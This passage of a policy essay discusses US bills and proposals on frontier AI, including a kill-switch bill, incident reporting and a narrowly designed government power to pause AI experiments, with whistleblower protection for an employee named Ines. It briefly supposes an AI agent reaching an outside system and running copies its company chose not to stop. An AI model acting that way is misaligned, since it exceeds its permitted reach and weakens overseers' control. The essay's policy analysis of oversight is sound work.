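Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has separately proposed giving the government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

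Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models to have a kill switch but leave the company responsible for using it. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the bill in September 2026, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said a broad mandate could cover ordinary software, such as tools that check drug prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His point about scope is fair, but a bill could limit the duty to the most capable models. A kill switch would not solve Ines's problem, because her company could already stop the copies and had chosen to continue.

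A power to suspend experiments would need a narrower design. An official could order a pause of, say, 72 hours when an agent has reached an outside system or a company has ignored its own published stop rule. A court or an independent panel would have to approve any longer pause, and the company could appeal immediately. The official would also need technical staff on call at weekends so that the order didn't arrive after the run had finished.

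Even a short pause has downsides, and a government might use a suspension power to punish a company it disliked. Limiting the power to specific events and requiring published reasons would reduce that risk. The official would still depend on somebody like Ines to report what was happening, so the power would work much better alongside a law that protected her when she did.
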